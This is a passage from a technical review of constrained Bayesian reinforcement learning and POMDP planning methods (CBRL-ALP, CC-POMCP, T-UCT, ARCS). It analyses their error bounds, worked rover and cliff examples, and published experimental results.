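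*Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (2022), which studies learning without a cost bound, assumes finitely many candidate environments instead. Each posterior is then a finite list of probabilities, so a finite set of beliefs can cover every possible posterior to any tolerance. The paper includes every corner belief in its cover and warns that too coarse a cover can make the agent certain of the wrong environment too early. CBRL-ALP has no corner beliefs in B̂, and its controllers tend to have the opposite problem of staying uncertain.

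### Adding the cost bound

This argument assumes that the optimal value at each belief is the best immediate reward plus the discounted optimal value of what follows. This does not hold under a bound on total cost, so Lee and colleagues use the dual program, which has no cost bound once the multiplier λ is fixed.

The penalised reward R − λC is at most Rmax + λCmax in absolute value, so the exact and approximate values at that price differ by at most

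> D(λ) = γ (Rmax + λCmax) ε / (1 − γ)².

Write g(λ) for the exact optimal value at price λ plus cλ, and ĝ(λ) for its approximate counterpart. The minimum of g is V*(c), at some price λ*, and the minimum of ĝ is V̂*(c), at some price λ̂. Each minimum is at most the value of the same function at the other function's best price, which gives

> V̂*(c) ≤ ĝ(λ*) ≤ V*(c) + D(λ*),
>
> V*(c) ≤ g(λ̂) ≤ V̂*(c) + D(λ̂).

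By the earlier slack argument, the Lagrange multiplier λ* is at most Rmax / (τ(1 − γ)). Substituting this bound for both multipliers gives the main theorem.

The substitution is not fully justified for λ̂, because τ is the slack of the exact problem and λ̂ belongs to the approximate one. The lowest-cost policy may have a higher cost in the approximate problem, by up to γCmax ε / (1 − γ)², which reduces the slack by the same amount. If the slack disappears, the approximate program may have no solution. The inequality with D(λ*) is unaffected, so the theorem still limits how far the program can overestimate the optimum, but its limit on underestimation needs a correction.

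Saldi (2018) deals with the same difficulty in *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* by first showing that a fine enough approximation keeps at least half of the slack. Here, this means ε must be at most τ(1 − γ)² / (2γCmax). The bound on the Lagrange multiplier then doubles, and the term Cmax in the main theorem becomes 2Cmax.

### The bound in the chain problem

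The five-state chain has γ = 0.99, Rmax = 10 and Cmax = 1. Only the forward action has a cost, so an agent can always achieve a total cost of zero, and the slack equals the bound. This is also true in the approximate problem, so the gap in the proof does no harm here. For a bound of 50, the theorem gives

> 0.99 × (0.5 + 1) × 10 / (50 × 0.000001) × ε = 297,000 ε.

No policy can earn more than 10 / 0.01 = 1,000, so the theorem is informative only if ε is below about 0.0034. The factor is 198,000 for a bound of 100 and 495,000 for a bound of 25.

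The price limit is only a small part of the problem. It allows a price of 20, but the values Kim and colleagues computed for a known slip probability imply a price between 1 and 2.5 near this bound. Without any cost bound, the factor is still 99,000. Halving the limit extends the useful range of ε only to 0.0067.

Lee and colleagues do not report ε for their tests, but one can estimate it for a single unknown slip probability. The first observation moves the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), by 0.5, to either Beta(2, 1) or Beta(1, 2). If B̂ comes from a single run of 50 steps, as their description suggests, it contains only one of these two posteriors. The closest the run can then get to the missing posterior is about 0.37. ε is therefore at least about 0.37, and the theorem allows an error of at least 110,000.

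Reaching 0.0034 would require a far larger set than the roughly 50 posteriors used in the 2017 experiments. With one unknown, any two different posteriors based on at most 200 observations are more than 0.0034 apart. None is close enough to replace another, so B̂ would have to contain all 20,301 of them.

### Planned and actual results

Even if ε were small enough, the theorem would compare only the optimal values of two planning problems. It does not cover the controller's reward or cost when it runs in the real environment.

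A calculation that is not in the 2017 paper shows how they can differ. The rover faces an endless series of journeys with γ = 0.9 and the same rewards as before. B̂ again contains Beta(1, 1), Beta(2, 1) and Beta(1, 2), and the cut-off is ε = 0.4, so the controller always moves to the nearest member.

If no cost bound is binding, the program's best policy tries the slope at Beta(1, 1) and Beta(1, 2) and takes the detour at Beta(2, 1). After a wheel slip at Beta(1, 1), the controller therefore never tries the slope again. A wheel slip at Beta(1, 2) returns it to Beta(1, 1), which is closest to the exact posterior, Beta(2, 2). The table compares the program's discounted estimates with the controller's true discounted averages over the uniform prior.

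| Quantity | Program's estimate | True average |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 56.2 | 60.5 |
| Attempts to cross the slope | 3.21 | 3.89 |
| Wheel slips | 1.32 | 1.20 |

The differences arise because the controller cannot record more than one success. After 20 crossings in a row, the program still uses a failure probability of 1/3 for the next attempt. On firm soil the rover keeps crossing for a long time, so it makes more attempts than planned and fewer of them fail.

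Whether this is dangerous depends on which events have a cost. Suppose each attempt has a cost of 1 because it wears the wheels, and the bound is 3.5. The program computes an expected cost of 3.21 and accepts the controller, but the true expected cost is 3.89. If instead only wheel slips have a cost and the bound is 1.25, the program rejects the same controller even though its true expected cost is within the bound. As in CALP, the computed cost can be too low or too high.

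The example also shows that the program's value, unlike CALP's, can lie below the optimum. The controller earns 60.5 on average, so the optimum is at least 60.5, above the program's value of 56.2.

The true optimum is also at most 65.1, the average for a rover that knows the slip probability from the start. The program is therefore fairly accurate, with an error between 4 and 9. The theorem without a cost bound would guarantee only that the error is at most 360, although no policy can earn more than 100.

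### A limit on the controller's actual cost

The method of proof can be extended to the controller itself. Lee and colleagues do not take this step, but it needs only their assumptions:

1. Suppose the controller is in the node (s, b) and b is the correct posterior. After one transition the correct posterior is b_sas′, and the controller moves to a member b′ within distance ε of it.
2. The controller's expected future cost from its new node is an average over θ of numbers between 0 and Cmax / (1 − γ). Averaging under b′ instead of b_sas′ changes it by at most Cmax ε / (1 − γ).
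3. The program makes this error at every step. With discounting, the errors add up to at most γCmax ε / (1 − γ)².

The controller starts in the node for the prior b₀, which is correct by assumption. Its true expected cost over the prior therefore exceeds the program's estimate by at most this amount. The same bound holds for the difference in reward, with Rmax in place of Cmax.

A designer could guarantee staying within the original cost bound by lowering it by this margin. In the chain, the margin is 9,900 ε and the largest possible cost is 100, so the method is useless unless ε is well below 0.01. In the rover example, the margin is 36, but the true cost of attempts exceeds the estimate by only 0.69.

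Hsu and colleagues also distinguish between an accurate value estimate and a good policy. Their agent chooses each action by looking one step ahead with approximate values. To guarantee a given accuracy for its actual reward, they need a cover whose radius is (1 − γ) / 4 times the radius they use to estimate the value of the starting belief. With γ = 0.99, the radius is 400 times smaller.

### Checking a controller before use

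A direct calculation gives a much sharper result than these limits. CALP's exact evaluation can be adapted by sampling θ from the prior, because θ stays fixed during a run. For a given θ, the next pair of visible state and posterior depends only on the current pair, so the controller and the environment form a finite Markov chain.

Let K_θ(s, b) be the controller's expected discounted cost from the node (s, b) in environment θ. It satisfies one linear equation per node:

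> K_θ(s, b) = Σₐ π(a | s, b) [C(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ θ(s, a, s′) Σ_b′ W(b′ | b_sas′) K_θ(s′, b′)].

The check then has four steps:

1. Draw many values of θ from the prior b₀.
2. For each, solve the equations and record K_θ(s₀, b₀).
3. Average the recorded costs, and do the same for the reward with R in place of C.
4. If the average cost exceeds c, lower the bound in the linear program, solve it again and repeat the check with the same draws, as in CALP's binary search.

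In the rover example, one can solve the equations by hand. For slip probability p, the expected discounted number of attempts is

> 1 / (0.1 + 0.09p + 0.81p²).

This is 10 if the wheels never slip, 2.88 for p = 0.5 and 1 if they always slip. Its average over the uniform prior is 3.89. Evaluating the controller only at the mean slip probability of 0.5 would therefore understate its cost, so the designer has to average over θ.

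The chain requires solving only 250 equations per draw. Solving them removes the chance variation between runs in the same environment, leaving only the variation between environments. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of an average of bounded numbers, shows that even in the worst case about 18,500 draws are enough to estimate the chain's cost to within 1 with 95% probability. Because the chain has a single unknown, p, numerical integration over a few evenly spaced values of p is enough, and 11 values reproduce the 3.89. The maze needs 13,200 equations per draw, but few of the coefficients are nonzero.

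Lowering the bound may fail to repair the controller, as it sometimes did in CALP. If the designer has another policy that costs less than c, choosing randomly between that policy and the controller before the start, with suitable probabilities, always works. With a bound of 3.5 on attempts, the rover can follow the controller with probability 0.89 and otherwise take the detour on every journey, which gives an expected cost of about 3.46.

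The average reward of a controller that passes the check estimates a lower bound on the optimum. CBRL-ALP provides no useful upper bound to compare it with, so the designer learns whether the controller is acceptable but not how much reward a better one could earn. The result also depends on the prior, but the separate values of K_θ show in which environments the expected cost is higher than c.

### Convergence with finer approximations

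Saldi objects that earlier work on approximating constrained problems with infinitely many states proved only that the optimal values converge. Such a result does not guarantee that the computed policy meets the cost bound in the original problem. The 2017 theorem has the same limitation.

His own method covers a bounded continuous state space with a finite grid and treats each state like the nearest grid point. It solves the finite problem with a slightly lower cost bound, as with the margin above. He proves that for any tolerance κ, a small enough reduction in the bound and a fine enough grid give a policy that satisfies the original bound and comes within κ of the optimum. The proof allows κ/3 each for the loss from lowering the bound, the error in the finite problem's optimal value, and the difference between the policy's planned and actual performance.

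Under stronger smoothness conditions, he also shows the error falls in proportion to (1/n)^(1/d), where n is the number of grid points and d is the dimension of the state. For a four-dimensional state like the cart-pole's, halving the error therefore requires 16 times as many points.

The result for policies requires that a small change in the state change the distribution of the next state only slightly in L1 distance. Posteriors violate this condition. If two rovers start from slightly different posteriors and both slip, each moves to a definite new posterior, and these new posteriors differ slightly. The two distributions over the next posterior do not overlap, so their L1 distance is 2 however close the starting posteriors were. Saldi's theorem on optimal values needs only a weaker kind of continuity, under which moving an outcome slightly counts as a small change.

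*Finite Model Approximations for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes with Discounted Cost* (Saldi, Yüksel and Linder, 2017) shows that this weaker continuity is enough for policies too if there is no cost bound. As the approximation becomes finer, the actual performance of the computed policy converges to the optimum. Saldi, Yüksel and Linder measure the distance between beliefs by how far probability has to move, for example with the Wasserstein metric. Two beliefs concentrated almost entirely at slip probabilities of 0.500 and 0.501 are then close, although the L1 distance between them is almost 2. A finite set can therefore cover all posteriors. They warn that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which CBRL-ALP uses for its weights, would require much stricter assumptions about which beliefs can occur.

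*Near Optimal Finite Model POMDP Approximation of Controlled Diffusion with Partial Information* (2026) still relies on weak continuity when it replaces beliefs with a finite set.

These convergence results also assume that the agent tracks its exact state or belief and looks up the nearest grid point only to choose an action. A CBRL-ALP controller instead overwrites its posterior at every step and continues from the replacement. An agent that kept its exact counts and used B̂ only to choose actions would be closer to the setting of these theorems, but it would have to store the counts. For beliefs, Saldi and colleagues prove convergence without a general rate, so a designer cannot use their theorem to work out how many posteriors are enough.

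## How the 2017 controllers performed in tests

Lee and colleagues' theorem guarantees almost nothing at the discount factors they used, so the evidence for CBRL-ALP comes from simulation. They tested CBRL-ALP on the chain and maze from 2012, a grid with a cliff, and the cart-pole. On the first three, they compared it with CBEETLE, using the same tied and semi priors as in 2012.

The tests used 200 trials of 2,000 steps in the chain and the cliff problem, 100 trials of 1,000 steps in the maze, and 100 trials of 10,000 steps on the cart-pole. The discount factor was 0.95 in the maze and 0.99 elsewhere, so steps after the cut-off would have counted for little.

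### The cliff problem

The cliff problem has 24 states and four moves. With probability 0.1, a move fails and the agent goes in one of the other directions at random. The reward is 20 for reaching the goal and −10 for falling off the cliff. The cost of a step is 2 on the cliff or one cell away from it, 1 at a distance of two cells, and 0 elsewhere. Since the discount weights of the steps add up to 100, a bound of 50 on the total discounted cost limits the weighted average cost per step to 0.5.

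In the chain, the agent incurs a cost only when it chooses the forward action. Near the cliff, a slip can move the agent into a costly cell it was trying to avoid, so the total cost depends directly on the unknown slip probability. This makes the cliff a better test of safe learning than either problem from 2012.

Lee and colleagues' cliff-walking problem differs from the standard textbook one, so results on the two cannot be compared. Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking* uses a grid of 4 by 12 cells. R Documentation's *Cliff Walking Gridworld MDP* describes a version without discounting, in which every step gives a reward of −1 and a fall gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start.

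### CBEETLE and CBRL-ALP on the finite problems

The table gives average discounted totals and computing times in minutes.

| Problem | Bound | CBEETLE reward | CBEETLE cost | CBEETLE minutes | CBRL-ALP reward | CBRL-ALP cost | CBRL-ALP minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, tied | 100 | 355.85 | 99.64 | 1.2 | 339.77 | 91.26 | 0.1 |
| Chain, tied | 75 | 305.02 | 74.96 | 2.1 | 315.22 | 71.46 | 0.1 |
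| Chain, tied | 50 | 243.54 | 50.03 | 9.7 | 289.86 | 48.37 | 0.1 |
| Chain, tied | 25 | 218.54 | 25.03 | 34.8 | 235.06 | 23.72 | 0.1 |
| Maze, tied | 20 | 1.02 | 19.04 | 242.5 | 1.03 | 19.09 | 39.3 |
| Maze, tied | 18 | 0.93 | 17.96 | 733.1 | 0.96 | 17.92 | 41.0 |
| Cliff, tied | 100 | 121.21 | 91.88 | 173.8 | 166.20 | 64.75 | 1.5 |
| Cliff, tied | 50 | 52.98 | 44.41 | 180.0 | 160.89 | 44.72 | 1.5 |
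| Cliff, tied | 30 | −104.52 | 54.64 | 206.8 | 150.19 | 25.99 | 1.5 |
| Cliff, semi | 100 | 51.55 | 91.25 | 485.0 | 161.05 | 51.65 | 7.9 |
| Cliff, semi | 50 | −78.80 | 63.03 | 594.7 | 158.44 | 42.28 | 7.9 |
| Cliff, semi | 30 | −117.80 | 43.09 | 657.4 | 146.91 | 22.44 | 7.9 |

The chain with the semi prior shows the same pattern as the tied version. CBEETLE earned more than CBRL-ALP with a bound of 100 (355.12 versus 327.10) and less with the three tighter bounds. CBRL-ALP's average cost was below the bound in all 16 settings.

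The two algorithms differ most clearly on the cliff problem. With the tied prior and a bound of 50, their costs were almost equal, but CBRL-ALP's reward was three times as high. With a bound of 30, CBEETLE had a higher cost than with a bound of 50, and its reward of −104.52 is worse than an agent would get by avoiding both the goal and the cliff. Even with the loose bound of 100, CBEETLE had a lower reward and a higher cost than CBRL-ALP, so the cost constraint is not its only difficulty. Lee and colleagues do not explain the failure or report how many sampled beliefs, basis functions or rounds they gave CBEETLE on this problem.

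CBRL-ALP was about 6 to 450 times faster. Tightening the bound hardly changed its running time, which depended much more on the size of the problem. With 50 posteriors, the linear program has 500 unknowns for the chain, 4,800 for the cliff and 66,000 for the maze, and the tied versions took about 0.1, 1.5 and 40 minutes respectively.

The maze times are not a fair comparison, because Lee and colleagues copied CBEETLE's maze results from the 2012 paper. When they ran CBEETLE themselves on the chain, it was up to 4.6 times faster than in 2012. A 4.6-fold speed-up in the maze would reduce CBEETLE's time from 733 minutes to about 160, which is still much longer than the 41 minutes their own algorithm took. The two algorithms' rewards in the maze are too close to tell which is better.

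### How close the chain results are to the optimum

For the chain, the table compares the rewards for the tied prior with the utopic values that Kim and colleagues listed in 2012. The utopic value for a bound of 100 equals the value of always moving forward when the slip probability is known to be 0.2. The other three appear to be the optimal values for the same slip probability under tighter bounds.

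| Bound | Utopic value | CBEETLE, 2012 run | CBEETLE, 2017 run | CBRL-ALP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 354.77 | 354.68 | 355.85 | 339.77 |
| 75 | 325.75 | 287.70 | 305.02 | 315.22 |
| 50 | 296.73 | 264.97 | 243.54 | 289.86 |
| 25 | 238.95 | 212.19 | 218.54 | 235.06 |

CBRL-ALP fell 2 to 4% short of the utopic value in every test. The shortfall was largest with a cost bound of 100, which rules out no policy. The best policy for the true slip probability always moves forward and has a cost of 100, but CBRL-ALP's cost was only 91.26, so its controller sometimes chose the other action. Belief slips may be responsible, since they can return a controller to a posterior under which moving forward looks less attractive.

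With a bound of 75, CBRL-ALP's reward is 10 higher than CBEETLE's, but CBEETLE's own two runs differ by 17. With a bound of 50, CBRL-ALP's advantage of 46 is better supported because CBEETLE's runs differ by only 21, although part of the advantage reflects an unusually poor CBEETLE policy. For comparison, choosing between CBEETLE's 2017 policies for bounds of 75 and 25 by a fair coin toss before the start would give an average cost of 50 and an average reward of about 262.

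With a bound of 50, the margin of error on the average cost is also larger for CBRL-ALP (1.10) than for CBEETLE (0.10). If these are 95% intervals, as they were in 2012, the standard deviation of the cost across runs was about 8 for CBRL-ALP and 0.7 for CBEETLE. CBEETLE's agent deducts every cost from its admissible cost and adjusts its behaviour, while a CBRL-ALP controller keeps no record of the costs it has incurred. CBRL-ALP's average cost was 48.37, so many of its individual runs probably exceeded 50. A bound on expected cost does not prevent this, as *Physical AI* (2026) also points out.

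### Detours around the cliff

Lee and colleagues also plotted how often the agent visited each cell under the tied prior. With a bound of 100, the agent headed for the goal as fast as possible. As they lowered the bound, it took a longer route, further from the edge.

Lowering the bound from 100 to 30 reduced the cost by 60% and the reward by less than 10%. The rewards are far above 20, so the agent must have reached the goal many times in each run, presumably starting again after each arrival. If it never fell and all trips took equally long, a reward of 166.20 would correspond to about 11 steps per trip, and 150.19 to between 12 and 13. This rough estimate suggests that a detour of one or two extra steps per trip was enough to avoid most of the costly cells.

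### The cart-pole

On the cart-pole, the agent receives a reward of −1 when the pole falls or the cart is 2.4 or more from the centre. The cost of each step is the cart's distance from the centre, so a cost bound of 30 means an average distance of 0.3. Lee and colleagues tested only CBRL-ALP on this task.

| Bound | Cost predicted by the program | Actual cost | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49.48 | 30.18 | −0.51 |
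| 40 | 40.00 | 15.99 | −1.12 |
| 30 | 30.00 | 7.03 | −3.19 |

All three controllers met their bounds, but the predicted costs were wrong. With a bound of 30, the cart stayed at an average distance of 0.07, and its actual cost was less than a quarter of the prediction. Lee and colleagues remark that the predicted cost matches the bound, but this is little evidence of accuracy, because a linear program's predicted cost equals the bound whenever the bound is binding.

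The error made the controllers needlessly cautious. A designer with a true limit of 30 would do better with the controller for a bound of 40, which has an actual cost of 15.99 and loses 1.12, compared with 3.19 for the controller for a bound of 30. The controller for a bound of 50 is only just over the limit, at 30.18 with a margin of error of 3.01. CALP only lowers the artificial bound when it searches for a better one, but here the designer would need to raise it.

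The discretisation is a likely source of the error, because a cart that moves only slightly in one step may stay closer to the centre than a model with 256 representative states can capture.

Lee and colleagues explain that under a tighter bound the agent tolerates falls in order to stay near the middle. If each fall earns −1 once and the cart then restarts, the rewards correspond to about one fall every 200 steps with a bound of 50 and one every 31 steps with a bound of 30. Tightening the constraint therefore made the system fail more often, because the designers had based the cost on distance and counted falls only in the reward.

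### One test environment for a bound over a prior

The cost bound limits the average cost over the prior, but every trial in the chain used the true slip probability of 0.2. A calculation that is in neither the 2012 nor the 2017 paper shows how much this difference matters.

1. With a slip probability of 0.8, the action that normally returns the agent to the start moves it forward 80% of the time. It then earns exactly what the forward action earns with a slip probability of 0.2, but at no cost.
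2. More generally, any policy has a mirror image with the two actions exchanged. The policy's cost with slip probability p and the mirror image's cost with slip probability 1 − p add up to 100.
3. An uninformative prior treats p and 1 − p alike. The best learner without a cost bound therefore has an expected cost of 50 over the prior, if it chooses its first action by a fair coin toss.
4. Bounds of 50, 75 and 100 thus exclude nothing. With a bound of 50, the optimal policy in the test chain would soon learn that slips are rare and move forward almost all the time. Its cost there would be close to 100 and its reward close to 355, well above the utopic value of 296.73.

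Both algorithms instead had costs of about 50 in the test chain, so they respected the bound in that environment but did not solve the problem as defined. The choice of B̂ may explain this for CBRL-ALP. If the 50-step random run that supplied B̂ took place in the test chain, CBRL-ALP planned almost as if the true slip probability were known. Its closeness to the utopic values would then show that it plans well for a nearly known environment, but would be weak evidence that it learns well. CBEETLE also plans at sampled beliefs and may have the same bias.

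Hand-picked test environments are common in Bayesian reinforcement learning. Castronovo, Ernst and colleagues (2016), in *Benchmarking for Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, argue that they bias comparisons, because one algorithm may be best in one environment and only second best in another, even with the same prior. They instead prepare each agent with the prior, draw many environments from a test distribution, run one trajectory in each and average the discounted rewards. They do this with a test distribution equal to the prior and again with a slightly different one, to see which algorithms tolerate a wrong prior. Averaging the costs in the same way would test whether CBRL-ALP satisfies the bound it is meant to.

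*Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (2024) reports that a constrained learner with a Dirichlet prior did well even though the true transition probabilities did not come from a Dirichlet distribution, and takes this as evidence of robustness to misspecified priors. This result does not replace the second test, because doing well in one environment shows little about how the learner would do in others to which the prior gives too little probability.

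### One baseline and few unknowns

The 2017 controllers were compared only with CBEETLE, which did so badly on the cliff that almost any working planner would have beaten it. The results do not include a simple agent that plans with its current average estimate and updates as it goes, although Poupart and colleagues had found in 2006 that such an agent came close to the optimum in the tied chain. Later papers compare more methods. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests its posterior-sampling algorithm against several existing methods on three constrained benchmarks, and *EUBRL* (2025), which has no cost bound, compares against both Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods.

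The finite problems with reported results have at most four unknown probabilities. Lee and colleagues describe a version of the maze with five but give no results for it. They also did not test the chain with all transitions unknown, on which BEETLE had failed. The cart-pole has 60 unknown numbers, but its linear model has a special structure, and there is no competing result to compare the controller with.

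## Online search in place of stored controllers, 2018–2024

The 2017 paper proposed scaling to larger problems and developing an online version as next steps. An online planner searches possible futures from its current situation before each action, instead of following a stored policy. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018) pursued both aims in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* with an algorithm called CC-POMCP, but only for environments that the designer can already simulate.

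### Searching with a price on cost

CC-POMCP extends POMCP, a planner that Silver and Veness published in 2010 for POMDPs without a cost bound. POMCP needs only a simulator, not a table of probabilities. The simulator takes a state and an action and returns the next state, an observation and a reward. POMCP runs many simulations from the current belief and collects their results in a tree whose nodes are histories of actions and observations.

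Lee and colleagues' baseline enforced the cost bound in the obvious way, by forbidding every action whose estimated cost exceeded it. It worked badly because early estimates come from nearly random behaviour, which usually breaks the bound whatever the first action is. When every action is forbidden, the baseline picks one at random.

CC-POMCP instead searches for the multiplier λ, the price of one unit of cost. At each decision it goes through these steps:

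1. Draw a hidden state from the current belief and start a simulation at the root of the tree.
2. At each node h, take the action with the largest value of Q_R(h, a) − λ Q_C(h, a) + κ √(log N(h) / N(h, a)). Q_R and Q_C are the average reward and cost of earlier simulations that took action a there, N counts visits, and the last term favours actions that the search has rarely tried.
3. On leaving the tree, add one node, finish the simulation with a simple default policy, and update the averages along the path.
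4. Find the action that now looks best at the root. If its estimated cost is above the bound c, raise λ, and if it is below, lower λ. Keep λ between 0 and (Rmax − Rmin) / (τ(1 − γ)), where τ is the slack.
5. When time runs out, collect the root actions whose values of Q_R − λQ_C are nearly equal to the best. Choose their probabilities so that the expected cost comes as close as possible to c.
6. Draw an action, execute it, and compute the budget for the next decision.

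The two plans from the CPBVI example can be treated as single actions, one with reward 10 and cost 6 and the other with reward 4 and cost 1, under a bound of 3. At λ = 1 the first action scores 4 and the second 3, so the search selects the first. Its cost exceeds the bound, so the search raises λ. At λ = 2 the scores are −2 and 2, so the search selects the second action, whose cost is below the bound, and lowers λ. It settles near λ = 1.2, where both actions score 2.8. Step 5 then mixes them in the same proportions as CPBVI, 0.4 and 0.6.

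Lee and colleagues prove that the difference between cost and bound always gives the right direction for changing λ if the planner solves the penalised problem exactly. Their convergence theorem for the tree search assumes that the search's cost estimates improve at a known rate and that the search starts a new tree after each change of λ. Under these assumptions, in the limit, each change either improves λ or occurs when the cost is already very close to the bound. The published algorithm keeps its tree when λ changes, so its averages mix simulations run with different values of λ.

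### The 2018 tests

On the three-state counterexample from 2011, CC-POMCP converged to the optimal randomised choice. The next test was Rocksample, in which a Mars rover crosses a grid, checks which rocks are good and collects them. Checking a rock or taking any action with a negative reward has a cost of 1, and the cost bound is 1. Lee and colleagues allowed ten minutes of preparation for CALP, the 2015 linear-programming method.

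With 3,201 states, CALP earned a reward of 12.77 and stayed within the cost bound. CC-POMCP earned 11.36 and also stayed within the bound when it had more than two seconds for each search. With 12,544 states, CALP's controller exceeded the bound at a cost of 1.20, while CC-POMCP earned 9.36 at a cost of 0.56. CALP produced no controller for the two largest versions, the larger of which has 7.4 million states, but CC-POMCP stayed within the bound on both.

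The last test was the video game Pong, which has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible memory states. Each step has a cost of 0 if the paddle is in the central area and 1 or 2 if it is further out. The reward is the agent's winning margin in points.

| Bound | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 133.00 | 21.00 |
| 100 | 99.88 | 19.27 |
| 50 | 49.95 | 17.88 |
| 30 | 30.40 | −0.07 |
| 20 | 25.36 | −17.80 |

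Under the tightest cost bound, the agent lost badly and still exceeded it by a quarter. A paddle that stays in the centre incurs no cost, so a policy within that bound probably exists and the search failed to find it.

In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* (2018), one reviewer foresaw the difficulty, objecting that the constrained problem is equivalent to a penalised one only for the optimal policy, so a search with limited time guarantees nothing about the constraint. Another reviewer called Rocksample surprisingly easy because what the rover learns about one rock is irrelevant to the others.

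### Drawing the environment at the root

These tests gave the planner a correct simulator. A designer who does not know the transition probabilities θ cannot supply one, but can draw θ from the posterior and simulate the resulting model. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) uses this approach for problems with observed states and no cost bound. Its algorithm, BAMCP, draws θ at the start of each simulation and keeps it until the simulation ends.

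Although θ never changes during a simulation, the tree accounts for learning. For example, if the prior over the slip probability on the rover's sandy slope is uniform, then of 600 simulations that try the slope twice, about 300 slip the first time, and about 200 of those slip again. The tree's estimate of the slip probability after one slip is therefore 2/3, which is what an agent with counts of (2, 1) would predict. The two match because high slip probabilities are overrepresented among the simulations that reach that node, in the proportion that Bayes' rule requires.

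Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (2018), in *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, extended the idea to hidden states. Their agent cannot see which transitions occurred, so it holds a belief over pairs of a state and a table of counts. The basic version of their algorithm, BA-POMCP, draws one pair for each simulation and adds 1 to a count at every simulated step. It must copy the whole table for each simulation, which becomes the bottleneck in large problems. A faster version draws one set of probabilities from the counts for each simulation and does not update the counts. Katt and colleagues prove that both versions converge to the same distribution of histories as the number of simulations grows.

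*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs* (2018) points out that POMCP's complexity does not depend on the number of states. Tree search can therefore handle the infinite number of possible count tables, which makes offline planning hard.

CC-POMCP could use the same simulator, drawing θ along with the state. Q_C at the root would then estimate the expected cost over the current posterior, the quantity that a Bayesian cost bound limits. Lee and colleagues cite Bayesian learning as a success of tree search, but no published work appears to test the two together under a cost constraint.

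The closest tested methods sample one model at a time. The algorithm in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* samples one set of transition probabilities per episode and solves the resulting CMDP by linear programming. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) also tightens the cost bound by a margin that shrinks over successive episodes. Both plan as if the sampled model were true, so their plans assign no value to the information an action would provide.

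### A budget that ignores the observation

Step 6 of CC-POMCP would cause trouble in such a combination because it updates the cost budget c without using the observation. If the agent chose its action with certainty, the update follows the 2011 admissible-cost rule, which subtracts the action's expected immediate cost from c and divides by γ. If the agent drew the action from a mixture that meets the bound, the action's Q_C replaces c.

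*Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024) shows that CC-POMCP can exceed its cost bound. In the paper's example, the bound is 0.5, there is no discounting, and an action with no cost leads to one of two states with equal probability. The first state always incurs a cost of 1, so the agent can meet the bound only by incurring no cost in the second. CC-POMCP carries a budget of 0.5 into both states, so it incurs a cost of 0.5 in the second state and its expected total cost is 0.75.

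The text of the 2018 paper describes a better rule than the one in its printed algorithm. This rule sets the new budget to the planned cost at the node reached after the action and observation, which would give budgets of 0 and 1 in this example.

A learning agent is especially vulnerable because it learns through observations. The following rover calculation, which is in neither paper, illustrates the problem. The rover again has two journeys left, and a slip costs 1. The bound is 2/3, which equals the expected cost of the exploring plan. That plan returns to the slope only after a success and earns 11.08 on average. After the first attempt, CC-POMCP deducts the expected cost of ½, leaving a budget of 1/6 whether or not the wheels slipped. A second crossing after a success has an expected cost of 1/3, so the rover can make it only half the time. Its expected earnings fall to 10.79, less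 than the 11 it would get from two detours.

Kurečka and colleagues propose a planner, T-UCT, that avoids this. Each node of its search tree stores a curve of the achievable combinations of cost and reward. To act, T-UCT chooses randomly between the actions that produce the two corner points on either side of the cost budget. It then gives each possible outcome its own budget, keeping the average over outcomes within the original budget. If some policy meets the cost bound, T-UCT can keep the expected cost from exceeding it by more than any chosen margin, given enough simulations per decision.

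Kurečka and colleagues compared the planners in shared code on problems with observed states, with 300 runs per configuration. On small grids with traps that can destroy the robot, T-UCT's average cost met the bound in 78% of configurations and CC-POMCP's in 59%. In a simulation of a vehicle that accepts repair jobs in Manhattan, CC-POMCP met the bound in 94% of configurations and T-UCT in 75%. However, CC-POMCP refused almost every job, and its reward was as low as a tenth of T-UCT's. The researchers blame both the budget rule and the slow convergence of λ.

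### Replanning and recursive constraints

Even with a correct budget rule, a limit on expected cost permits plans that the agent would reject later. In the earlier tunnel example, the plan that always takes tunnel A has an expected cost of 8 after a report of rocks, and it meets the limit only because its expected cost is 2 after a report of clear ground.

Suppose the rover heads for tunnel A, gets a report of rocks, and solves the problem again with the same bound. It has incurred no cost so far, but tunnel A would cost 8, so the new plan sends it to tunnel B. Ho and colleagues point out that heading for tunnel B from the start would have earned more. In their test of this example, the offline planner CGCP earned 12.00 when it kept to its original plan, but only 6.12 when it replanned after each step.

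Their remedy is the stricter problem described earlier, the recursively constrained POMDP, which applies the bound after every history. Its budget follows the same formula that CC-POMCP uses for actions chosen with certainty, but the plan must respect these later budgets from the start, so there is no reason to overturn it when replanning. This rules out the plan that always takes tunnel A.

Ho and colleagues prove that some optimal policy for this problem never randomises. If an admissible policy randomises between actions, taking only the best of them is also admissible and earns at least as much. In the 2011 counterexample, where earning 0.95 required randomising, the stricter criterion lowers the best achievable reward to 0.81. It also discourages exploration in the rover example. After a successful crossing, it still deducts the expected cost of ½ for a slip that never happened, so the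 exploring plan is inadmissible and the best policy takes two detours.

Their algorithm, ARCS, grows a tree of beliefs and budgets. It first computes a policy with nearly the lowest possible cost, uses it at the edge of the tree, and discards any node where even the lowest cost would exceed the budget. If ARCS stops, the policy it returns is admissible and close to optimal, but it may never stop. The table compares ARCS with CGCP. A violation means the remaining budget became negative during a run.

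| Problem | Bound | CGCP reward | CGCP violations | Replanned CGCP reward | Replanned CGCP violations | ARCS reward | ARCS violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel example | 5 | 12.00 | 51% | 6.12 | 0% | 10.00 | 0% |
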